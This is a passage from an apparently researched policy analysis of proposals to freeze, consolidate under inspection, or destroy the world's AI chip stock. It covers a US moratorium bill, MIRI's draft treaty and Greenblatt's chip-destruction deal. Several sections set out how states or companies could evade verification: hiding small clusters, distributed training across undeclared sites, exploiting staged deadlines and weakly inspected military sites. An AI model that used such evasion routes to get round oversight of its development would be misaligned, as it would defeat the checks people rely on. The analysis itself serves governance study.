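The bill counts a site as an AI datacentre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The second covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling, whatever it is used for. With as much computing power per megawatt as the largest known sites, a 20-megawatt site would support about 22,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector could apply the second test by checking the outside of the building and the electricity contract, without knowing what the computers were calculating, so it is much easier to enforce than a limit on use.

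The moratorium has no provision for switching off datacentres that already work, and it does not stop anyone from buying chips and storing them. It also does not define "upgrading". Swapping old chips for Blackwells would surely count. Replacing a failed H100 with another H100 looks more like a repair, and if the government allowed it, an owner with a large stock of spares could keep a datacentre at full capacity for years.

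The bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI datacentres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would be nearly every country. The ban would be much broader than the controls on China because it would cover allies, and networking and storage equipment as well as chips. It would also forbid transfers within those countries. A datacentre in France, for example, could keep using its American chips but could not legally sell them to another French company for AI. The ban is meant to stop work from moving abroad and to give other governments a reason to pass similar laws.

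The bill would require the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report with an entry for each AI datacentre, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances, wages and jobs. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the entries. The report would be the first official list of American AI datacentres, and would replace much of the searching through permits and satellite images that researchers do now.

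But the reports don't have to include the number of chips. Anyone could estimate it from the energy use, with the same uncertainty about the type of chip that researchers already face. The required contents are a minimum, so the department could add a chip count without a new law. It might have to, because inspectors cannot tell whether an owner has upgraded a datacentre unless they know what was in it before.

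### The superintelligence ban and the objection to acting alone

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, but the summary does not mention datacentres or existing chips. Companies could apparently keep both and use them for anything the pause did not cover.

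ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, supports banning it in a single country but opposes a single-country ban on datacentres. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that American companies could go on improving their methods with the datacentres they have. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equal to GPT-2, which may have cost $43,000 in 2019, now costs about $73. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast frontier training would improve. Still, Leahy and Alfour are right that companies could keep improving their methods, and the same is true under any freeze that leaves existing chips in use.

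They also argue that companies would move the work abroad, and that a one-sided ban would be "unilateral disarmament" because China would have no reason to follow. They recommend an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. The export ban in S. 4214 partly addresses the concern about work moving abroad, but companies could still rent chips that are already outside the United States.

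The word "disarmament" seems too strong for a measure that would not remove any existing chips at the start. If the United States stopped adding chips at the end of 2026, with a world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents and today's national shares, it would have around 36 million and China around 5 million. Huawei's output in 2026 is probably below 1.2 million, even assuming that Nvidia makes every other new chip in the world. If that output doubled every year, Huawei would need about four years to make up the difference. Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling, or leaks in the export ban could shorten this considerably. Leahy and Alfour are right that a lasting halt needs China's agreement, but the United States would have some years to seek it.

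Neither bill is close to becoming law. S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Both are very unlikely to pass in the few weeks left, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The chip measures have better prospects because they are part of the defence bill.

### How fast the stock would shrink on its own

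If governments stopped all new supply, either through laws like Sanders's in every country or by closing the factories under a treaty, the installed chips would gradually disappear. Some would break, and owners would retire others that still worked because newer chips did more with the same electricity and floor space.

In 2024, Meta published figures on hardware faults during the training of its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of heavy use, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in their memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. The true rate of permanent failure was probably lower, since a restart or repair fixes some faults, and chips under a lighter load may last longer. A reasonable guess for the low end is 3 per cent a year.

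It is harder to estimate when chips are retired. The big technology companies' accounts give some idea, because they spread the cost of servers over the time the company expects them to be useful. In 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate for some servers to five and a half years. Amazon shortened its own for some equipment from six years to five, and gave the fast pace of progress in AI as a reason. It expected to want better chips sooner, though its existing ones had not begun to break sooner.

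The table shows how much of the stock would be left under three assumptions. The last column adds a rule that owners retire every chip at six years old, and assumes that sales had kept doubling every nine months up to the freeze.

| Years after new supply stops | 3% fail each year | 9% fail each year | 9% fail each year, and owners retire the rest at six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 81% |
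| 5 | 86% | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 78% | 47% | None |

Because most of the stock is so new, retirement makes almost no difference in the first two years, but after that it matters more than anything else in the calculation. The last column reflects retirement habits that a freeze would probably end, because owners retire working chips to make room for better ones, and there would be no better ones to buy. An old chip would be worth more every year, as long as it earned more than its electricity cost. The smuggling figures hint that buyers still want old chips when new ones are hard to get. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 were A100s, a model that Nvidia released in 2020 and had since replaced with one about three times as fast.

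The columns without retirement are therefore the better guide, but they assume a constant failure rate, which is a simplification, and few AI chips have yet spent eight years in heavy use. If the rate doubled from 9 to 18 per cent after the fifth year, about a third of the stock would be left after eight. Shortages of fans, power supplies or network parts could also put working chips out of use, unless the freeze exempted spare parts. Spare chips would delay the loss of capacity. At the end of 2025, at least 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were not yet running. Kept as replacements for the other 16 million, they could have held working capacity steady for nearly three years at a failure rate of 9 per cent a year.

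The date when a limit on new supply starts matters more than the rate at which chips fail. If the stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, eight years of failures at 9 per cent a year would leave some 24 million, more than the world had at the end of 2025. The last three months of 2026 alone will probably add about 10 million, and failures would take more than two years to remove as many. Better methods would also offset the loss of chips. Even at the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett reports, threefold a year, the 83 per cent of chips left after two years could do more than seven times as much work as the full stock could at the start, although progress might slow once researchers had no new chips to experiment on.

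A freeze could keep the problem from growing and would make each surviving chip easier to track. But it would reduce the stock very slowly, since breakdowns alone would take about 24 years to cut it by 90 per cent at the higher failure rate and about 76 years at the lower one.

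## The MIRI draft agreement: moving chips into monitored facilities

Installed chips would take decades to break, so a treaty meant to work sooner has to cover them directly. MIRI's draft agreement covers them in more detail than any other text. Each country would have to declare every group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, keep those chips in buildings that inspectors can enter, and accept permanent checks on what the chips compute. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep running their existing models.

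The draft therefore covers nearly the whole installed stock but takes little of it out of service. Owners keep their chips, and large datacentres stay where they are. A country has to give up its chips only if it breaks or leaves the agreement.

### How the draft changed

Aaron Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* described an early version of the agreement in August 2025. That version had an inspecting body called the IAIA, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a threshold of eight H100-equivalents. In September MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an online annex to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The published draft renamed the body the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) and raised the threshold to sixteen. The ISIA would have its own inspectors and a council of fifteen states, including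 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The ISIA's council would decide most matters by majority.

The November report by Scher and colleagues replaced the ISIA with a "Coalition Technical Body", which mainly coordinates the work of national governments. The United States and China do much of the inspecting themselves and rely heavily on their intelligence services. They are also the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and either can veto what the technical body does. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps this arrangement. The two powers would probably find it easier to accept, but it makes taking chips away from either of them much harder.

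### Declaring the chips and moving them

The duty to consolidate applies to any set of chips above the threshold that are in the same place, connected by fast links or working together on a task. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each government must update its register at least every 90 days.

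Countries must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even domestically. The Coalition Technical Body has to approve each transfer, whereas the ISIA would only have had the right to watch it. Inspectors should be able to reach any facility from an international airport within about 12 hours. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the technical body can tell it to move its chips into fewer sites.

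Consolidating a datacentre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would mostly involve paperwork, cameras and guards. The chips would stay in place under private ownership, provided that inspectors could secure the building. Almost half of the world's capacity is in the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, and most of that could presumably stay where it is. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a smaller number of secure facilities. Clusters between those sizes could stay if the existing building was good enough.

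Small owners would therefore bear most of the disruption. A university laboratory with 24 H100s would have to send its servers to somebody else's building and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not think this "overly onerous". That seems right for most users, but some organisations buy their own chips to keep medical or commercial data on their premises. The draft forbids breaking up clusters to escape the threshold, so an owner could not split 24 chips into two sets of twelve.

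To soften this, the report suggests that governments could buy the chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored facilities but keep control of them. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them in secret. If an American owner refused, the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, but it would have to pay compensation.

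### Why the threshold is sixteen chips

An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster allowed outside the monitored facilities, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second when running at half their peak speed. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the size that the draft bans altogether. Someone with such a cluster could therefore pass the first threshold but would find it impractical to reach the second.

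MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year training run would be longer than any so far, and that others might detect it in that time. MIRI also wanted the threshold not to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the threshold. MIRI compares a cluster of sixteen H100s to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

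A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce, and even clusters of sixteen are far smaller than outsiders can expect to find. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. The threshold is a compromise between the size that might be dangerous and the size that a government has some chance of finding through sales records, informants and the police.

The two-year figure applies only to training a model from scratch. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because anyone can already download many of them. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, which is practical. The sixteen-chip threshold therefore gives much weaker protection against someone improving a strong existing model, which may be the more tempting way to cheat.

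Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to come down, perhaps to eight, the limit the book describes as clearly safe. A threshold of eight would double all the times, so 10^24 FLOP would take four years and 10^23 about five months. The head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

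Better training methods could make any such change insufficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall from sixteen chips to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be below a single H100. Consumer computers would eventually become a concern too, and the paper says that monitoring those is probably impossible and that it would be wrong to try. This is its main reason for banning much AI research along with large training runs.

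MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) has already tightened the cluster definition by adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on total memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. This makes it harder to train a large model across many small undeclared clusters.

### How long it would take

Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large datacentres in days or weeks. Moving chips from the smaller ones would take longer, partly because the receiving facilities might need more space, power and cooling. They therefore mention a phased alternative to the single 120-day deadline. Countries would bring clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents into the system within 10 days, those of more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones after that.

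An appendix to the report contains a different schedule, which is faster for large clusters and slower for small ones. The table shows this schedule alongside the time the largest cluster not yet registered would need for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Deadline | Clusters registered by then | Largest cluster that may still be missing | Time it needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 28 hours |
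| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 100 | 4 months |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 16 | 2 years |

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to finish moving chips into monitored facilities. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest clusters, since finding them would mean going through years of sales records and interviewing the people who install and repair servers. Negotiators would have to decide whether to set a deadline that most countries would probably miss.

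It makes sense to start with the largest clusters because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the big datacentres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious movements. MIRI expects most chips to be registered quickly, even though most clusters would not be. But this estimate relies on a statistical curve it fitted to data on AI supercomputers, which probably reveal little about how many clusters of 20 or 50 chips exist.

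Under a staged schedule, owners with later deadlines also know how long they have left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging could give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret datacentres. Going by the table, a cluster of 10,000 H100s that was missing after the first day would have nine more days before its deadline, enough for seven forbidden runs. The operator would be breaking the law, because owners must report every cluster above sixteen H100s from the first day, but inspectors might not arrive in time to stop the runs.

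The negotiations would give governments much more warning of inspections than any schedule in the treaty. Scher worries that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret facility first. The remedy is to register chips early, and the report recommends that governments start tracking all domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents now and gather intelligence on their rivals' clusters. Old sales records would also help, since a government that decides to cheat in 2028 can't easily change what Nvidia recorded in 2026.

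### New chips, and what the old ones may do

The draft lets factories keep making AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the making of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually sell chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, whereas a country that built its own chip industry and then left the agreement could supply itself for much longer.

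The November version also allows the Executive Council to cap annual production, which *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* did not. The cap would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion", so the total stock would probably stay level or grow somewhat.

Inspectors in the declared facilities would mainly have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Since training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, they could allow fast links within groups of, for example, 64 chips and only slow links between groups. Scher says that the right group size and link speed are still open questions, and that better methods of distributed training might make this approach ineffective.

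Governments already station inspectors in some private facilities. Scher and colleagues note that every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors, and that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless an inspector is present. However, these inspectors work for the US government, and a company would accept them more easily than officials from a rival power.

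If the available methods cannot adequately verify that chips are doing nothing forbidden, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This clause could take more chips out of service than any other, and its effect depends on how capable AI models have become. According to the MIRI draft, it was not obvious in August 2025 that existing models could advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Since then, models have done a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

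Inspectors would now also have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming, even when the same model was doing both for different users. Slow links between chips would not help, because this research does not require chips to exchange much data. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard such monitoring would be and warn that it might become impossible. If it did, the draft as written would require owners to switch off the chips that run the most capable models, ending many of the existing services the agreement was designed to preserve.

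### Military sites

Intelligence agencies and armed forces have clusters far above the threshold, and they may not want them monitored at all. The draft doesn't exempt these clusters, but it allows different methods for sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less physical access for foreigners. MIRI admits that other members might think this unfair.

A more serious problem with the compromise is that the sites where a government would most naturally hide a secret project would have the weakest checks. The automated methods that could replace a human visit are the least mature, and the authors argue that inspectors need physical access because the security of present chips is too weak. Inspectors could insist on switching off a military cluster that they could not verify, but under the November version the American or Chinese government could veto that decision if the cluster was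 its own.

A government might allow a military site's power use and network traffic to be measured from outside the building. These measurements could at least rule out a very large training run, but they would provide a much weaker guarantee than the one for a commercial datacentre.

### Why the alternative is destroying chips, for now

Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles". An inspector who cannot visit a chip has to rely on what the chip or its owner reports. Chipmakers could write firmware that makes existing chips report their location, but owners could decline to install it, and a government that holds the chips could probably defeat the security anyway. Nobody can vouch for a chip outside a monitored facility, so if a treaty can work only when there are few such chips, its members have to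 move the others into monitored facilities or get rid of them.

A government could also seal small clusters where they stood, with the power off, and the paper mentions switching chips off until better technology exists. But the owners would lose all use of the chips, and inspectors would still have thousands of addresses to visit. Most owners would surely rather have remote access to chips in another building than keep them sealed on site.

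Monitoring built into the chips could change this. A suitable chip could prove where it was and what kind of work it was doing, and it might be possible to shut it down remotely. Inspectors could then supervise it in its owner's building, so the small laboratory could keep its servers.

Scher and colleagues base their timeline for this on a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop a system that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected, though less secure versions might be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress, so they still expected it to take two to five years from late 2025.

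The system would then have to be installed on the chips. The CNAS report suggested that waiting for new chips with the system built in might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could instead add it to existing chips in one or two years, if governments were already tracking those chips. If installation starts only after development ends, monitoring without consolidation would become possible between late 2028 and late 2032 by adding the system to existing chips, or between late 2031 and late 2034 by replacing them.

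Adding built-in monitoring to old chips requires knowing where they are, so governments would still need the register, and probably much of the consolidation, in the meantime. Owners would also replace old chips more slowly under the agreement, because the draft would restrict research into better chips and might cap production. While sales grow as fast as they do now, a law requiring built-in monitoring in every new chip would soon cover most of the stock, so governments that want this option would do well to pass one while that growth lasts.

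### Violations, withdrawal and the missing end

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. It can then ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspect site at 24 hours' notice. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware.

Under the November version, the council could compel a smaller country to surrender chips, but it could not compel the United States or China, which have most of them. Each of the two has to agree to any council decision, including a challenge inspection on its own soil or an order to hand over its own chips. The ISIA's council could have ordered such an inspection or handover by majority vote.

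The United States and China would have to rely on what the draft calls "Protective Actions" to enforce the agreement against each other. Any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may act without waiting for the council, first through measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging, seizing or bombing the chips. The member must stop once inspectors have verified that the offender has surrendered or destroyed its chips. Consolidation makes such an attack easier, which the paper presents as an advantage because the threat should deter cheating. But the threat may also give a nervous government a reason to keep some chips off the register. An American strike on a Chinese datacentre, or the reverse, would risk a war between nuclear powers.

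Only the withdrawal clause requires a country to give up essentially its whole stock of chips. A member may leave after 12 months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. During that year it must move all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The authors found no earlier withdrawal clause with such a requirement.

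The MIRI paper concedes that it would be hard to make a country ship its chips abroad before leaving the agreement, and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A government that leaves because it wants superintelligence has the least reason to give up its chips. If it expelled the inspectors, it could start a forbidden training run at once instead of waiting out the one-year withdrawal period.

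Scher and colleagues list stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or require chips to have a licence that several countries must keep renewing. They could also put important datacentres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if the owner's government left the agreement. These measures would work without the departing government's cooperation, which makes them more credible than a promise to disarm when it leaves. But a kill switch would let a rival shut down hospitals and banks that had come to depend on AI, and hackers might find a way to use it.

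The draft also has no fixed end date. It is meant to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which the authors think could take decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of successful research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle them now.

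The Executive Council would eventually have to judge, again by consensus, whether the conditions had been met. If the American government became convinced that it could build superintelligence safely and the Chinese government disagreed, the limits would stay. The Americans could accept this or withdraw. If they withdrew, the draft would require them to give up their chips before they could use them.

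## Proposals that each side give up a share of its chips

Under MIRI's draft, a country would lose chips only if it broke or left the agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has suggested a much simpler deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. He specifies neither the fraction nor the level. He presents this deal as fairly easy to verify, whereas people often dismiss agreements to slow AI as unverifiable.

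Greenblatt also points to *Cull the GPUs*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop. Kokotajlo now has a different main proposal, which would leave the chips in use. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview, he wants the United States and China to slow down under a verified deal, be open about their work and spread the benefits of AI widely.

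### Why destruction is easier to check than use

Inspectors who monitor how chips are used must keep doing so for as long as the agreement lasts, and some forbidden work looks very much like permitted work. Barnett adds that monitoring could fail even if nobody had tampered with the instruments, as long as each side thought tampering was likely. The destruction of a chip has to be checked only once. Officials from both countries can test the chip and watch it being shredded without learning what it computed or for whom.

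Destroying chips also reduces the risk if the agreement later collapses, because destroyed chips can't be put back to work. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if a slowdown broke down, companies could immediately use all the chips it had left in place for AI research. Forethought thinks this could start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, even if a shortage of computing would otherwise have prevented one.

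The main weakness of Greenblatt's deal is that it does not restrict how owners use the chips they keep. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, running smaller companies' models, and research in biology and robotics. If each country destroyed half its chips, the leading developers could in principle outbid everyone else for the remaining half and lose no capacity. After a 90 per cent cut, they could take over all the surviving chips and lose less than 80 per cent of their capacity. A small cut might therefore badly disrupt ordinary services while barely affecting the work it was meant to slow.

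Greenblatt thinks his deal is probably worse than a well-executed comprehensive agreement, which would let people keep using the chips for safety research or ordinary business. His proposal is best seen as a fallback for governments that want to slow down but cannot agree on how to monitor each other's chips, or don't trust the monitoring.

### When the cut would happen

Tying the cut to a level of AI capability lets both countries keep using their chips until the danger seems serious, but it requires them to agree on when that is. Barnett points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to convert a benchmark score into a level of risk. The most capable models may also be unreleased. A government whose companies were ahead could deny that they had reached the agreed level, and the other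 government might have no way to tell. Barnett recommends that the two governments start sharing information about their companies' internal progress, which would help each check the other's claims.

A long wait also makes a fixed percentage cut less effective, because the stock of chips keeps growing. The computing capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the total stock is growing at about the same rate. A 90 per cent cut at the end of 2026 would leave about 5 million H100-equivalents out of 50 million. The same cut a year later would leave 12.5 million. To reach 5 million then, the two countries would have to destroy 96 per cent of the stock, and a year after that more than 98 per cent. If the treaty is meant to keep computing capacity below some dangerous level, it should probably set the number of H100-equivalents that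 may remain rather than a fixed percentage to destroy.

### What a counting error does

Each country would need a good estimate of how many chips the other had. Suppose that the count misses a share *m* of a country's chips, and that the country then destroys a share *d* of the chips that were counted. It keeps (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) from the counted part and all of *m*, so the share of the original stock that remains is

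(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) + *m*.

If the count misses 5 per cent of a side's chips, a 90 per cent cut in the counted chips leaves that side with 14.5 per cent of its chips instead of 10, and a 50 per cent cut leaves it with 52.5 per cent instead of 50.

| Share of chips missed | Left after a 50% cut | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% | 2% |
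| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 20.8% |

The deeper the cut, the more accurate the count has to be. If the count misses 5 per cent of a country's chips, a 50 per cent cut leaves the country with 5 per cent more than the treaty intended, a 90 per cent cut leaves it with 45 per cent more, and a 99 per cent cut leaves it with almost six times the intended number. This is a problem for the proposal because only a deep cut would reliably affect the leading developers.

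The same percentage error in counting chips also matters more to China than to the United States. If Chinese inspectors missed 5 per cent of the roughly 36 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2026, they would miss 1.8 million, more than a third of China's 5 million. A 90 per cent cut would leave China with half a million, so the uncounted American chips could outnumber China's remaining stock by more than three to one. If American inspectors missed 5 per cent of China's chips, they would miss only 250,000. China therefore needs the more precise count but is less able to get it, since most of the relevant sales records belong to American companies.

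### Whether anyone can count to within 5 per cent

Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies on both sides to estimate the number of chips to within 5 per cent fairly easily, which he considers good enough for a minimal version of the deal. He reasons that nobody will make a serious effort to hide chips until quite late, so ordinary business records will exist for most of them. During negotiations, the governments could also prove to each other how many chips they have.

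Doubters reply that the public estimates are nowhere near that accurate. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by 50 per cent on how many chips Huawei would make in 2025, and it is not obvious that spies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Each government might also refuse to trust production records from the other's companies, particularly if they had only weeks to reach a deal.

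The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly supports Greenblatt, because it assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large datacentres are. But knowing a datacentre's location is not enough to estimate the number of chips in it to within 5 per cent. Estimates from satellite images are much rougher than that, whereas inspectors inside the building could count the chips.

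Five per cent looks achievable for the United States if its government lets China inspect the accounts and visit the sites. Five companies own most of the American chips, and China could compare the totals with South Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory, since neither government controls those records. For China, the figure seems optimistic, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that put the number for 2024 alone at "tens to hundreds of thousands". The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to, but it would have to persuade the Americans that it had found them all.

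Greenblatt refers to the chips that each country's developers control, presumably including those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or elsewhere. Rented chips affect China's total far more than the 5 per cent error under dispute, and their owners may be in countries that have not signed the treaty.

Some opponents of such agreements think counting chips is irrelevant because China would cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the Chinese government favours arms control for AI because it intends to break the rules while American companies, which can be taken to court, obey them. It compares this strategy to Germany's under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War.

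If this is right, the argument is stronger against a treaty that regulates use than against one that requires destruction. American officials would see the declared Chinese chips being shredded and would not have to rely on Chinese courts. China could still cheat by leaving chips off its declaration or secretly making new ones. How much it would gain from hidden chips depends on whether the treaty sets equal percentages or equal ceilings.

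### Equal shares or equal ceilings

The United States had about five times as much AI computing as China in mid-2025. The estimates of 36 million and 5 million for the end of 2026 make the ratio about seven to one. That ratio stays the same if both countries destroy the same percentage of their chips, but the American lead disappears if both have to come down to the same ceiling.

The table compares four possible deals, in millions of H100-equivalents. In the last column, China has left 1 million of its 5 million chips off its declaration.

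| Terms | United States keeps | China keeps | China keeps if it hides 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each destroys 50% | 18 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Each destroys 90% | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Ceiling of 5 million each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ceiling of 1 million each | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cutting both countries' stocks by the same percentage would favour the United States. It would destroy many more chips than China but still have seven times as many, and if the treaty also limited new supply, China could never catch up. Setting the same ceiling for both would favour China. With a ceiling of 5 million, China would give up nothing and the United States would give up 31 million chips, or 86 per cent of its stock. Congress seems very unlikely to approve that. American supporters of export controls also see the US lead in computing as the main reason China might agree to slow down, since the alternative for China is a race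 it is losing.

Equal percentages also protect the United States against cheating better than a shared ceiling does. If China hid a fifth of its chips, it would still have much less than half as many as the United States after a 90 per cent cut, but twice as many under a ceiling of 1 million. The United States could therefore accept a less accurate count under equal percentages, but China could not, because even a small error in counting the American stock would considerably worsen China's disadvantage. If the count missed 5 per cent of the American chips and none of the Chinese, a 90 per cent cut would leave the United States with 5.2 million, more than ten times China's half a million.

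As a compromise, the country with more chips might give up a larger share of them. If the United States destroyed 95 per cent of its chips and China 80 per cent, the United States would keep 1.8 million and China 1 million. The United States would still be ahead, but China would have narrowed the gap more than it could expect to by buying or making chips in the next few years. Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow could set equal ceilings because the two arsenals were already about the same size, which is not true of the American and Chinese chip stocks.

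A deal between only the United States and China would also benefit other countries. About 18 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to those countries, which would be about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the two powers then destroyed 90 per cent of the chips on their territory, they would have 4.1 million left between them, less than half as many as everyone else. American companies own some of the chips abroad, and Washington could include those in its share. But the two powers would have to bring in the other large holders before making deep cuts, or developers could move their work to countries that still had plenty of chips.

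### How far back a 90 per cent cut would take the world

At the current growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock of AI chips takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold. A 90 per cent cut at the end of 2026 would therefore leave the world with roughly as many chips as it had in the second half of 2024.

A tenfold cut would undo fewer months of growth in frontier AI than in the total stock of chips, because frontier AI has been growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the cut would undo about 17 months of that growth. The largest datacentre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A tenth of that is 150,000, a size that the largest datacentre at the time passed between September 2024 and February 2025.

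These figures cover only the hardware. Researchers would keep the better methods they had found since the world last had so few chips. Barnett reports that such methods improve by between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If nobody added chips after a 90 per cent cut, improvement at the lowest rate would make up for the lost chips in 25 months, and at the highest rate in about seven months. Developers could then once again train a model as good as the best one from before the cut.

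If a counting error left 14.5 per cent of the chips instead of 10, the delay would fall from 25 months to 21 at the low rate of progress, and from seven months to just under six at the high rate. A 50 per cent cut would cause a delay of only eight months at the low rate and two at the high rate. Even a perfectly executed 99 per cent cut would cause a delay of only about four years at the low rate and just over one year at the high rate. Each tenfold reduction adds the same delay, so destroying the next few million chips would add as much as destroying the first 45 million, but would be much harder to verify.

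The real delay could be longer than calculated, because past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to progress after such a cut. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and they would have a tenth of the chips to run them on. Some improvements also save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so they would help less if developers could do only small runs. And since AI systems now do a growing share of the research, a shortage of chips would reduce the number of these systems at work as well as the number of experiments.

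The calculation could also overestimate how much the cut would slow progress. Existing models would survive it, and they would presumably already be very capable when the agreement came into force. Companies would prioritise research when allocating their remaining chips. They could also concentrate on methods that need less computing, which they have had less reason to do while chips were becoming more plentiful. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Greenblatt's deal has no such limits, and adding them would require checking what people do, which destroying chips was supposed to avoid.

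A delay of seven months to two years might still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate the more comprehensive agreement that Greenblatt prefers, or to install monitoring equipment on the remaining chips. But by available estimates, developing monitoring that is secure against a capable state would take two to five years, so this work would have to begin before the cut.

### Why one cut is not enough

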